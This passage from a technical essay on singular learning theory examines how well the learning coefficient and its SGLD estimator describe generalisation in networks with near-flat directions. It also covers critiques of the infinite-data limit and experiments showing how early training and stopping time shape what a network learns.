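To estimate the coefficient at trained weights w*, they draw samples from the distribution proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

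with β = 1/log n. The second term keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*. This works because, if the volume grows as ε^ρ, the average excess loss under the first term alone is exactly ρ/(nβ). The samples come from SGLD, the noisy version of gradient descent, and each costs about as much as one step of SGD.

The second term biases the estimate. A direction with curvature h should contribute ½ but instead contributes

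½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

With 50,000 examples and γ = 1, directions with curvature well below 0.0002 contribute almost nothing to the measured coefficient. Many near-flat directions are therefore measured as flat, even though each contributes in full to the limiting coefficient.

The estimates can be tested on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known. In these networks, with up to 100 million weights, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values at exact minima and at minima that SGD had found. Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

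No one knows whether the estimates are right for ordinary large networks. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who helped develop the estimator, points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that deep linear networks are less degenerate in some important ways than networks with nonlinearities. For language models, he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

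*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) derives a way to find each direction's contribution to the learning coefficient without sampling. If the excess loss grows as t²ᵏ with distance t from the minimum along some direction, that direction contributes 1/(2k). The Fisher matrix's value along it grows as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, so the growth rate gives k. Unlike a degenerate direction, a sloppy direction has a small but nonzero Fisher value at the minimum.

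*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) applied this to trained networks. In one transformer block, the measured k was 1.95, compared with the 2 implied by the activation function. In a vision transformer trained from scratch, the method found a hidden neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, the degenerate directions it found were symmetries of the architecture, which can't affect behaviour on any input. Adding up the contributions to get ρ also requires knowing how the degenerate sets intersect, which can be worked out only in simple cases.

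### Image networks under different training settings

Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. The training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it couldn't distinguish them.

This is evidence that the coefficient tracks something relevant to generalisation on familiar kinds of images. It is much weaker evidence that SGD behaves like Bayesian inference, because Watanabe's formula contains no learning rate, batch size or momentum. With the same network, prior and data, it gives the same result for all these runs. The noise-driven drift toward wider parts of a valley would explain the pattern at least as well.

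### Bayesian and SGD transitions in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the posterior with SGD directly. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is non-zero, compresses them to two, and is trained to reconstruct all six. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and six columns and b contains six biases. The columns of W can be drawn as six points in a plane. At several parameter settings where the gradient of the loss is zero, the non-zero columns form a regular polygon.

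| Solution | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The pentagon leaves one column and its bias partly free. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, which raises the coefficient by 3/2.

For each of several values of n, they generated ten datasets and sampled the posterior. The posterior mass moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, compared with a predicted transition at about 600. The two leading terms alone, with the losses in the table, give about 445, so the bounded terms are not negligible at this size, as Murfet says in the interview.

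They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square solution. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The loss stayed level for long periods at values belonging to the same family of polygon solutions, then dropped suddenly. The estimated learning coefficient rose with each drop. SGD therefore moved from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity, as the posterior does when n grows.

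However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest jump in the posterior. SGD moved instead to the pentagon with a positive bias. That solution has the same coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so by the leading terms it is less probable than the hexagon at every n. The runs that started near a square lasted 4,500 epochs, a training time of t = 1,125. SGD may not have reached the hexagon because it is too far from the pentagon or because a barrier separates them. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker link between training and the posterior, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every jump during training corresponds to a jump in the posterior, but a jump in the posterior need not appear in training.

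### Transformers that choose between two rules

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar pattern in small transformers, which Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input. The networks first approached a solution that works for new relationships, then settled on one that had memorised the relationships used in training. The second solution had a higher estimated coefficient than the first. So the stopping time again affects what the network does in new cases.

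The most relevant experiment for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is in *Patterning* (2026), where Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested sequences of parentheses. The training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned, since a network that only counts gets them all wrong.

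They used 30 previously trained networks to estimate how each training example affects the learning coefficient of each solution. They constructed extra examples meant to raise the coefficient of one solution or the other. Both rules classify these examples the same way, so the examples don't reveal the intended rule. For each dataset, they trained 100 networks, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

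| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | raise the coefficient of nesting | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" sequences | raise the coefficient of counting | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned. It raised the nesting solution's estimated coefficient, left the counting solution's nearly unchanged, and made all 100 networks count. The second shifted the networks toward nesting, but not for the planned reason. Both coefficients fell, and the nesting solution's fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation may not hold for changes this large, because it assumes very small changes to the data.

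These results support a connection between the coefficient and what SGD learns. But on the original data, networks that differed only in their random seed and data order learned different rules. If SGD sampled from the posterior, even a difference of 1 between the coefficients would give odds of roughly n to 1, and nearly all the networks would learn the same rule. Either the coefficients are almost equal on the original data, or the starting weights and the order of examples matter in a way the leading terms don't capture. The extra examples also change the gradients from the first step, so they could affect early training even if SGD has no preference for low coefficients.

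In the same paper, Wang and Murfet changed how strongly a language model with 3 million parameters learned from repeated text. Giving the repetitions no weight almost completely prevented a circuit for copying earlier text from forming, and doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. This is a weaker test because most theories of learning would predict the same result.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the approach to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends it to agents that learn from rewards. The latter paper says that the theory for Bayesian learning has been confirmed in small models, but that its connection to stages of SGD training is a conjecture. Murfet reports that language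 models with 3 million weights go through four or five stages that mostly don't show in the loss curve, but says it is unclear whether such transitions matter in very large models.

### What the theory assumes and leaves out

Watanabe's formula holds in the limit as the number of examples n goes to infinity while the model and its number of weights stay fixed. The formula alone doesn't determine how large n must be for the limit to be a good approximation. At n = 50,000, log n is about 11 and log log n about 2.4, so the bounded terms can easily matter. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that the terms of order n, log n and log log n and the constant terms can all compete. Critics of the theory dispute whether the limiting coefficient is informative at realistic n.

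The standard versions of the formula also require a loss without kinks, which excludes many ReLU networks, and a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood that always holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

Training time does not appear in the formula. Training ten times as long on the same examples changes λt in every direction, where λ is again curvature, but does not change n, ρ or the free energy. The starting weights enter the formula only through the prior, which affects the bounded terms. Murfet says these terms could favor some regions over others over a significant range of n, and speculates that this might explain the known effects of the starting scale in deep linear networks.

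Applying the theory to a training run requires a further assumption. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the hypothesis that SGD at step t behaves like the posterior for some sample size n that grows with t. Nobody has derived such a correspondence. Larsson points out that singular learning theory takes n to infinity and uses the population loss, while his analysis of noisy gradient descent takes the learning rate to zero and uses the loss on a fixed training set. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's tempered posterior is one attempt to connect the two settings.

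Proponents of the theory acknowledge that its application to SGD is unproven. Wang and Murfet write that the correspondence between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Lau and colleagues say that the learning coefficient's role in favouring some solutions over others has been rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes the strategy as modelling SGD as an idealised Bayesian process, then checking the predictions on real networks.

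Murfet thinks the predictions are most likely to carry over when two solutions are close together and training must take one of two possible next steps. If the solutions are far apart, he expects the outcome to depend on the path of training across large parts of weight space, which is very hard to describe in Bayesian terms.

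## Does that prediction hold when the degeneracy is only approximate?

In Watanabe's limit of unlimited data, a direction with a curvature of one trillionth adds as much to the learning coefficient as the most sharply curved direction in the network, while an exactly flat direction adds nothing. With few enough examples, nobody could tell the nearly flat direction from the exactly flat one.

### A coefficient that depends on the amount of data

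The two-weight loss L = ½(w₁² + εw₂²) has a learning coefficient of 1 for every ε above 0, and of ½ for ε = 0. To see what a measurement would give, take n data points and a Gaussian prior with variance 1 on each weight. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−nL − ½w₁² − ½w₂²), and w₂ has variance 1/(1 + nε) under it. The measured coefficient is n times the average excess loss. Once n is large, w₁ contributes ½ and the total is

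½ + ½ · nε/(1 + nε)

| Data points n | Measured coefficient, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Measured coefficient, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.995 | 0.5 |

The model with ε = 10⁻⁸ looks degenerate up to about a million examples, although strictly it isn't. The usual estimator replaces n with n/log n, which moves the halfway point from 100 million examples to about 2 billion.

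The difference also affects the theory's main prediction, the posterior odds between solutions. Suppose solution A is exactly flat along w₂, solution B has curvature ε = 10⁻⁸ there, and they are otherwise identical. With n examples, the odds in favour of A are √(1 + nε). At a million examples, the odds are 1.005 to 1, whereas the leading term of Watanabe's formula gives 1,000 to 1. At 10 billion examples, where the measured coefficient has practically reached its limit, the true odds are about 10 to 1 and the leading term gives 100,000 to 1.

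The formula is still correct, because it allows for further terms that stay bounded as n grows. One of them here is ½ log ε, or −9.2, which cancels most of the leading term of 11.5 even at 10 billion examples.

Lucius Bushnaq's post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* helps explain the jump at ε = 0. If a model has d weights and its Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues at a minimum, the learning coefficient ρ satisfies

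r/2 ≤ ρ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Each curved direction adds ½ to ρ. Along a direction without curvature, the loss can't begin with a cubic term, because it would then drop below its minimum on one side. Its first term is therefore of fourth order or higher, so the direction adds at most ¼. In the two-weight model, any ε above 0 makes r = 2, so ρ = 1. With ε = 0, ρ is between ½ and ¾.

The bound requires knowing which eigenvalues are exactly zero, and numerical measurements can't establish that. Bushnaq suggests counting an eigenvalue as zero in practice if it is too small to matter at a chosen noise level. The bound then also depends on scale.

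### From one direction to a whole spectrum

With many directions of curvature hᵢ, the measured coefficient is half the sum of nhᵢ/(1 + nhᵢ). Each direction's contribution rises from 0 to ½ as n passes 1/hᵢ. If every eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a factor exp(−c), as in sloppy models, the total grows like

½(1 + ln(n)/c)

For c = 1, the measured coefficient is about 5 at 10,000 examples and 7 at a million. In a model with 40 such weights, it gets close to its limit of 20 only at around 10¹⁷ examples. Until then, it keeps rising and the free energy grows with the square of log n, whereas the formula has a term proportional to log n.

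This is half the number of directions that training settles in time t, with n in place of t. So the same spectrum has about the same effective degeneracy for Bayesian inference with n examples as for gradient descent with training time n.

In an actual run, t and n can be very different. A network that sees each example once, in batches of B, has n = B × steps and t = η × steps, so t/n = η/B. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 500, t is 5,000 times smaller than n. In directions with curvature between 1/n and 1/t, the data determine the weights, but plain gradient descent hasn't had time to move them to those values. With evenly spaced eigenvalues and c = 0.1, there are about 85 such directions.

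### The same count but different positions

Even if t and n were equal, the weights would not end up in the same places. Along a direction where nh is far below 1, the data carry almost no information about the weight, so the posterior is nearly the same as the prior. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) proved an exact version of this for linear regression with k weights, n < k examples, and a Gaussian prior that is equally wide in all directions. The posterior variance then equals the prior variance along k − n directions.

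Gradient descent leaves the weights at their starting value along such a direction. So if the prior matches the distribution of starting weights, a large collection of trained networks will be distributed along it much like posterior samples. The table gives the variance along one direction when the prior and the starting weights both have variance 1.

| Curvature times n, or times t | Variance under the posterior | Variance across gradient-descent runs |
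|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.09 | practically 0 |

The agreement disappears as training converges along the near-flat direction. Bayesian inference retains some uncertainty because the data are limited, whereas noiseless training runs all converge to the same minimum of the training loss.

A single network's prediction differs from the Bayesian one even where the variances agree. In the two-feature regression, the correct value of w₂ is 1. If the training data hardly constrain w₂, Bayesian prediction averages over its prior, which gives w₂ = 0 on average and a loss of ½ on new inputs. A single network keeps its initial w₂ and has a loss of ½(w₂ − 1)². This loss averages 1 over random starts, but it is 0 for a network that started at w₂ = 1 and 2 for one that started at w₂ = −1.

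The posterior can thus describe the range of behaviour to expect from many networks. It leaves out information in each network's recorded starting weights that would help predict what that particular network will do.

### Effective dimension and learning capacity

Researchers could count parameters at a finite scale long before anyone applied singular learning theory to modern networks. One such measure is the effective dimension of a Hessian with eigenvalues hᵢ, which is the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + z), where z is the curvature at which a direction counts as half a parameter. For a quadratic loss, half the effective dimension at z = 1/n exactly equals the measured coefficient.

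Maddox and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, widening them further lowered both the test loss and the effective dimension, even though it added weights. They found a similar relationship in convolutional networks of varying width and depth, provided the training loss was low.

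They computed only the leading eigenvalues because most of the others are close to zero. Ignoring the rest could be a poor approximation for a large language model with a long tail of small eigenvalues, since 100 million directions that each count as a hundredth of a parameter add up to a million parameters. The effective dimension also changes with the parametrisation, so they compared only models with the same parametrisation.

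LaMont and Wiggins took a related measure from physics in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017). They treat the number of examples as an inverse temperature, and define the learning capacity by analogy with heat capacity:

C = −n² dU/dn

Here U is the average loss under the posterior. With little data, the prior fixes the parameters, so they add nothing to the capacity. With plenty of data, each parameter adds ½. In between, the capacity can plateau at a multiple of ½, much as the two-weight model stays near ½ until n approaches 1/ε.

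For a single direction of curvature h, C is ½(nh/(1 + nh))², so it rises slightly later than the measured coefficient but reaches the same final value.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated this quantity for trained networks in *Learning Capacity*. They trained 100 networks at each of about 15 dataset sizes, varying the data subset and random seed, then calculated the capacity from how quickly the test loss fell as the dataset grew.

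| Network and data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), Wikipedia text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

These values are between 0.1% and 2% of the number of weights, far below the 50% that a regular model would reach with unlimited data. A further experiment used artificial data whose input variances fell off exponentially. The same fully connected network had a capacity of 1,117 when the variances fell slowly and 70 when they fell steeply, so the data determined fewer directions when the inputs were sloppier.

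They also counted the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to 1/n, a measure derived from a bound on generalisation error. This count was of the same order as the learning capacity. As the dataset grew, the two measures rose together in the fully connected network (rank correlation 0.99), but in a small convolutional network the correlation was only 0.2, which could easily be due to chance.

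In most of these networks, the capacity seemed to level off at the largest dataset sizes, which might suggest that the limit is within reach. Chen and colleagues estimated the capacity by fitting an S-shaped curve, which has to level off eventually, but they report similar estimates from fitting a polynomial. In two of their networks, the capacity was still rising at the largest sizes. Levelling off is also compatible with a very long tail of directions that would start to matter only with far more data.

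### How fragile is exact degeneracy?

Dmitry Vaintrob wrote both essays that criticise singular learning theory's reliance on exact singularities. In the first, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he accepts that the theory is correct for any fixed network once n is large enough, but objects that the limit depends on the exact population loss. Researchers usually identify a singularity in a simplified version of the loss, and a small difference between that version and the exact loss can remove it. He argues that almost all loss functions have ordinary minima, apart from the flat directions that the architecture's symmetries guarantee.

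For example, the loss w⁴ has a learning coefficient of ¼, and adding εw² raises it to ½ however small ε is. But with n examples, w² is typically around 1/√n, so the added term becomes larger than w⁴ only when n reaches about 1/ε². If ε is 0.0001, the coefficient of ¼ remains a good approximation up to nearly 100 million examples.

Fragility in the limit is therefore a weak objection by itself. Vaintrob says much the same, and asks at which scales a singular approximation to the loss describes Bayesian learning. His stronger argument is that real spectra often have no gap between large and small values.

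He considers a network that learns to factor a matrix into two others. Its learning coefficient depends on how many of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero. In weight matrices from trained networks, he says, most singular values roughly follow a power law i⁻ᵅ, with α around 0.3 to 0.5, so they are small but not zero. Treating all values beyond some cutoff as zero works only if n is well above 1/s² for the smallest singular value s kept and well below 1/s² for the largest one dropped. With α = 0.4 and a cutoff after the hundredth value, n would have to be well above 39.8 and well below 40.1, which is impossible.

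Vaintrob reports that the truncated model gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but he leaves out most of the calculation. He also notes that matrix factorisation may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

His other example is a network that learns addition modulo a fixed number. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts that, to a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn at random from one common distribution, and he cites experiments that confirm this. The free energy then consists mainly of a fixed amount per neuron, computed by numerical integration. No single singularity can account for this amount, because it is not a rational number, as a learning coefficient must be.

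### A network that learns to output zero

The second essay, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), takes a case that should suit the theory. The network has one input x, 128 hidden neurons and the output

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The correct output is always zero, so if every a is zero, the output is right whatever the b's are. Vaintrob therefore took the limiting coefficient to be 64, half the number of a's.

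He then split the output into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another because the inputs are Gaussian. The loss is the sum of the squared coefficients, and only odd degrees occur. Because tanh is so smooth, the squared coefficient of the degree-k polynomial shrinks rapidly with k, roughly as exp(−π√k) if the b's are at most about 1.

With n examples, a polynomial has no effect on the posterior unless n times its squared coefficient is at least about 1. About ½(ln(n)/π)² polynomials therefore matter, and each adds at most ½ to the measured coefficient. The measured coefficient therefore can't exceed roughly 5 at a million examples, and reaching 64 would take on the order of 10²² examples. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment, the measured coefficient also grew with the square of log n.

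Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, pointed out a mistake in the limit. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) gives an exact formula for networks with one input and one output. For 128 neurons, the result is 260/46, or about 5.65.

The limit is so much lower because the network can also suppress the higher polynomials by making the b's smaller. Near zero, tanh(bx) is approximately bx − (bx)³/3, and higher powers of b shrink faster. Reducing all 128 b's by 1% lowers the logarithm of the volume by 128 × 1%. If K polynomials matter, it also loosens the constraints on the a's, which raises the logarithm by (1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2K − 1)) × 1%, or K² × 1%. The two effects balance when K is √128, or about 11. After that, additional data make the b's smaller instead of bringing in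 more polynomials, so the measured coefficient stays near 11/2.

With the corrected limit, the same rough estimate puts the levelling-off at a few million examples. Constant factors could change this number 100-fold or more, but it would still be far below 10²². So for a network of this width, the argument no longer shows that the limit is out of reach.

The prediction partly holds. The number of examples required for the limiting coefficient to apply still grows faster than any power of the width. For 10,000 neurons, the limiting coefficient is 50, and the estimated requirement is about 10¹⁹ examples. With fewer examples, the limiting coefficient is wrong, and the measured coefficient depends on how quickly the Hermite coefficients of tanh shrink. A quadratic approximation wouldn't help either, because every entry of the Hessian is zero at the point where all the weights are zero.

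Gerraty also objected to extending the result to other activation functions. In a two-layer linear network, the learning coefficient doesn't depend on the number of hidden neurons once there are enough of them, and he says the same is true of some ReLU networks. In such networks, the amount of data needed to reach the limit may not grow with width.

Watanabe uses the same task, with added noise, to argue that singularities remain important in wide networks. He compares a network that learns both layers with one whose first layer is frozen, so that the b's stay at random values. The frozen network is a regular model, and its coefficient is half the number of a's. The figure of 64 is therefore correct for a network with a frozen first layer. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, he finds that the excess error on new data is about 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most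 about 13,700/n for the network that learns both layers.

These values are again for the limit where n goes to infinity while the width stays fixed. His derivation also includes a finite-n version for the frozen network, in which each direction contributes in proportion to nh/(1 + nh). By the rough estimate above, a frozen network with one input and 128 neurons would have an excess error much closer to 5/n than to 64/n at a million examples, so the advantage of training both layers would hardly be visible yet.

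### Flatness that comes from training

Training can also make an ordinary minimum seem degenerate, and some researchers call the result a "pseudo-singularity". One possible source is early stopping, which leaves many different weights possible along directions where training has not converged. Another is gradient noise. Once training reaches the noise floor, the level of loss that the noise maintains, smaller differences in loss may be too small compared with the noise to guide the weights. On this view, arguments about volume and free energy might apply from that point, long before training gets near a true minimum.

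Early stopping does have this effect, by the settling law, but it gives training no reason to prefer a region with more volume.

The case for noise is weaker. As the valley example showed, noise can dominate every step without stopping steady progress along the floor. Volume would decide the outcome only if the weights also spread through the whole low-loss region, and SGD noise is usually too weak along the flattest directions to spread them that far.

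### Does the limit have to be reached?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that studying the limit of unlimited data is the wrong way to explain generalisation. Classical learning theory already shows that any reasonably well-behaved method generalises given enough data. The puzzle is that networks generalise from datasets that are small compared with the range of functions they could express.

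He also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior in practice. The theorems that establish this dominance require a smooth loss as well as unlimited data, and he describes a two-parameter loss on which a random walk spends most of its time away from the most singular point.

Even with a smooth loss, the concentration can be extremely slow. For the loss w₁²w₂², again with both weights between −1 and 1, the most singular point is the origin, where the two lines of zero loss cross. The table shows how much of the area with loss below 1/n lies near this crossing, with both weights within 0.1 of zero.

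| Data points n | Share of the low-loss area near the crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 42% |
| 10¹² | 69% |
| about 10⁷⁹ | 95% |

The small square at the crossing covers only 1% of the total area but holds far more than 1% of the posterior. Still, a substantial part of the posterior lies outside it at any realistic n.

In his reply under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agrees that singular learning theory is not yet a theory of deep learning, and he counts the infinite-data limit among its main open questions. But he thinks only experiments can show whether the asymptotic formula is accurate at a given n, and says it has worked surprisingly well at fairly low n.

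His evidence is the toy model of pentagons and hexagons, which has only 18 weights. Vaintrob lists models with up to about 20 parameters as one of the two settings where singularities do explain the measured coefficient, so both of them would have expected this success. It is only weak evidence about a network with millions of weights.

Defenders of the theory also object to calling it a theory of infinite data. Much of its mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on n examples and the population loss. They say its central finding is that the geometry of the population loss governs generalisation at finite n. They add that physicists and statisticians routinely use asymptotic expansions of this kind when n is far from the limit.

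The two-weight model supports the point about geometry. The population loss determines the model's measured coefficient at every n, through the volume of weights with excess loss below about 1/n. Replacing that volume curve with its limiting exponent would be a mistake, because with ε = 10⁻⁸ that exponent is 1, but the curve behaves as if it were ½ over most of the practical range.

### What each side has established

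Vaintrob considers the estimator's measured coefficient a useful summary of how much volume a solution occupies at a given scale, whether or not a singularity is responsible. He objects only to calling it the learning coefficient. His criticism is therefore compatible with the experiments in which the coefficient tracked test accuracy or rose in stages during training.

The limiting coefficient can be badly misleading at realistic n, as the critics say. The two-weight model proves this, and the calculation for a geometric spectrum shows that the gap can persist over many orders of magnitude. The critics have not shown that this happens in every large network, or that singularities are unimportant in all of them. The best-developed example relied on a limit that was more than ten times too high, and the matrix example still lacks a full published calculation. Vaintrob himself expects singularities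 to matter at relatively coarse scales, in small parts of a model such as the circuit that performs modular addition.

Measuring the coefficient of one trained network over a wide range of n, or of sampling temperatures, would help answer this question. If the measured value stayed level over several orders of magnitude, there would be a clear gap between the directions that matter and the rest, and treating the rest as exactly flat would be a good approximation over that range. A steady rise would point to a sloppy spectrum. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* reports that the measured values don't level off as the theory predicts in the cases of interest, but it gives no measurements from large networks. In the transformer that Meterez and colleagues studied, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues fall almost in inverse proportion to their rank. If a quadratic approximation holds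 there, the measured coefficient should keep rising nearly in proportion to n over the range of n that corresponds to these eigenvalues.

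## What changes when early training or the stopping time is changed?

If leftover starting values determine a network's behaviour on new inputs, changing the start or length of a training run should change that behaviour, even if the final training loss is the same. If degeneracy determines it, most such changes should make little difference. Researchers have run many experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Few of these experiments measured curvature, so many of the results show that training history matters without showing that near-flat directions are the reason.

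### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of examples and different random alterations of the images. They then computed the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They called the network stable from step k if the error along the line rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two ends.

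When the copies separated at the start of training, the error along the path between their weights rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, an MNIST classifier. The other networks became stable later in training.

| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
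| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run after every split, and the results did not change.

A rise in error along the line means that the copies ended in separate valleys. If they differed only along near-flat directions, the loss would hardly change between them. The experiment shows when the valley is determined, much like the freezing time that Yang and colleagues found on MNIST, but not where in the valley a copy ends up, which can still matter. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a study of runs that shared their early training and ended in one large region of low loss. Each network was accurate, but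 only a few correct predictions were common to all of them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, calls these designs forked-run experiments. It also mentions a proposal by Lubana and colleagues to treat a loss barrier between two networks as a sign that they work differently inside.

### One small change to the weights

Random batches disturb the two copies at every step. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead gave both copies identical batches and changed one copy's weights once. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training put the final networks in separate valleys. Similar changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier.

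A longer warmup and a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive, but neither removed the effect. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barriers, so the copies probably differ in more than the order of their neurons.

Near-flat directions cannot explain this, because a small change along one of them stays small. The effect must involve directions along which training amplifies changes, like the roughly 500 that Belrose and Scherlis found in their digit classifier. But the distance between the copies grew more slowly than the simple exponential that constant negative curvature would imply.

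In language models, the sensitive period can come much later. Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, 2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and tested it at ten points. At step 2,000, they changed the weights by a nominal 0.00001 and replayed the same batches. After 200 more steps, the changed and unchanged models gave different top predictions for the next token 35.7% of the time, although their validation losses were nearly equal. Their answers differed on 28 of 200 multiple-choice questions, but both models scored 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 changed none of the answers.

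With two other seeds, the selected sensitive points were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The effect was far smaller in continued training of OLMo-1B, a public model with about 1.5 billion weights, where the disagreement was about 2.3%.

After 1,000 steps, the small model's two versions had nearly equal losses, but the KL divergence between their predictions on the same text was about 0.20. By the Fisher formula, a near-flat displacement would barely change predictions on familiar text, which suggests that the versions don't differ only along near-flat directions. Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the similar losses. Where a model is almost undecided between two tokens, swapping their order hardly affects the average loss.

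### Barriers made of curvature

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) address near-flat directions more directly in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and searched for curved, low-loss paths between the final weights. The loss stayed nearly constant along most of each path, but the curvature rose toward the middle.

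They then started SGD at points on a path and projected every step back onto the path. The weights moved toward the nearer end, where the curvature was lower, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. This is the noise-driven drift toward wider parts of a valley, and it was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

The paper models this with the loss ½g(y)x² and equal noise in both directions. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights at position y is proportional to 1/√g(y). (The paper gives 1/g(y) because its derivation drops a factor of ½.) With 100 curved directions instead of one, doubling all their curvatures divides the probability by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so a path can be practically impassable even if the loss never rises along it.

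For runs that shared their first k epochs, these curvature barriers remained even at values of k for which the loss barrier had disappeared. Early training can therefore affect where the weights end up along a path of nearly constant loss. This confinement differs from slow settling because noise pushes the weights back. It would take a separate test to find out whether the confinement affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

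### Damage that later training does not repair

Changing the early data can have larger effects than nudging the weights. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained networks on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp images for a fixed 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

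They also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. Sensitivity peaked around epoch 30, and late blurring did little or no harm. Temporarily turning the images upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with white noise did less damage than blurring them. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the main result with an 18-layer ResNet.

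The settling law does not predict this. Blurred images contain almost no fine detail, so the weights that respond to fine detail lie along near-flat directions during this phase. When training switches to sharp images, the curvature along those directions should rise, and 160 epochs should be enough for the weights to settle, as in a normal run.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that the effect needs no nonlinearity. It depends on the depth of the network and the structure of the data, and it arises from competition between pathways. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal a signal of variance 1, which the network has to output. Each feature passes through two weights in a row, with products u₁ and u₂, so the network outputs u₁ + u₂ times the signal. If the two weights in each pair start out equal, both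 products follow

du/dt = 2u(1 − u₁ − u₂)

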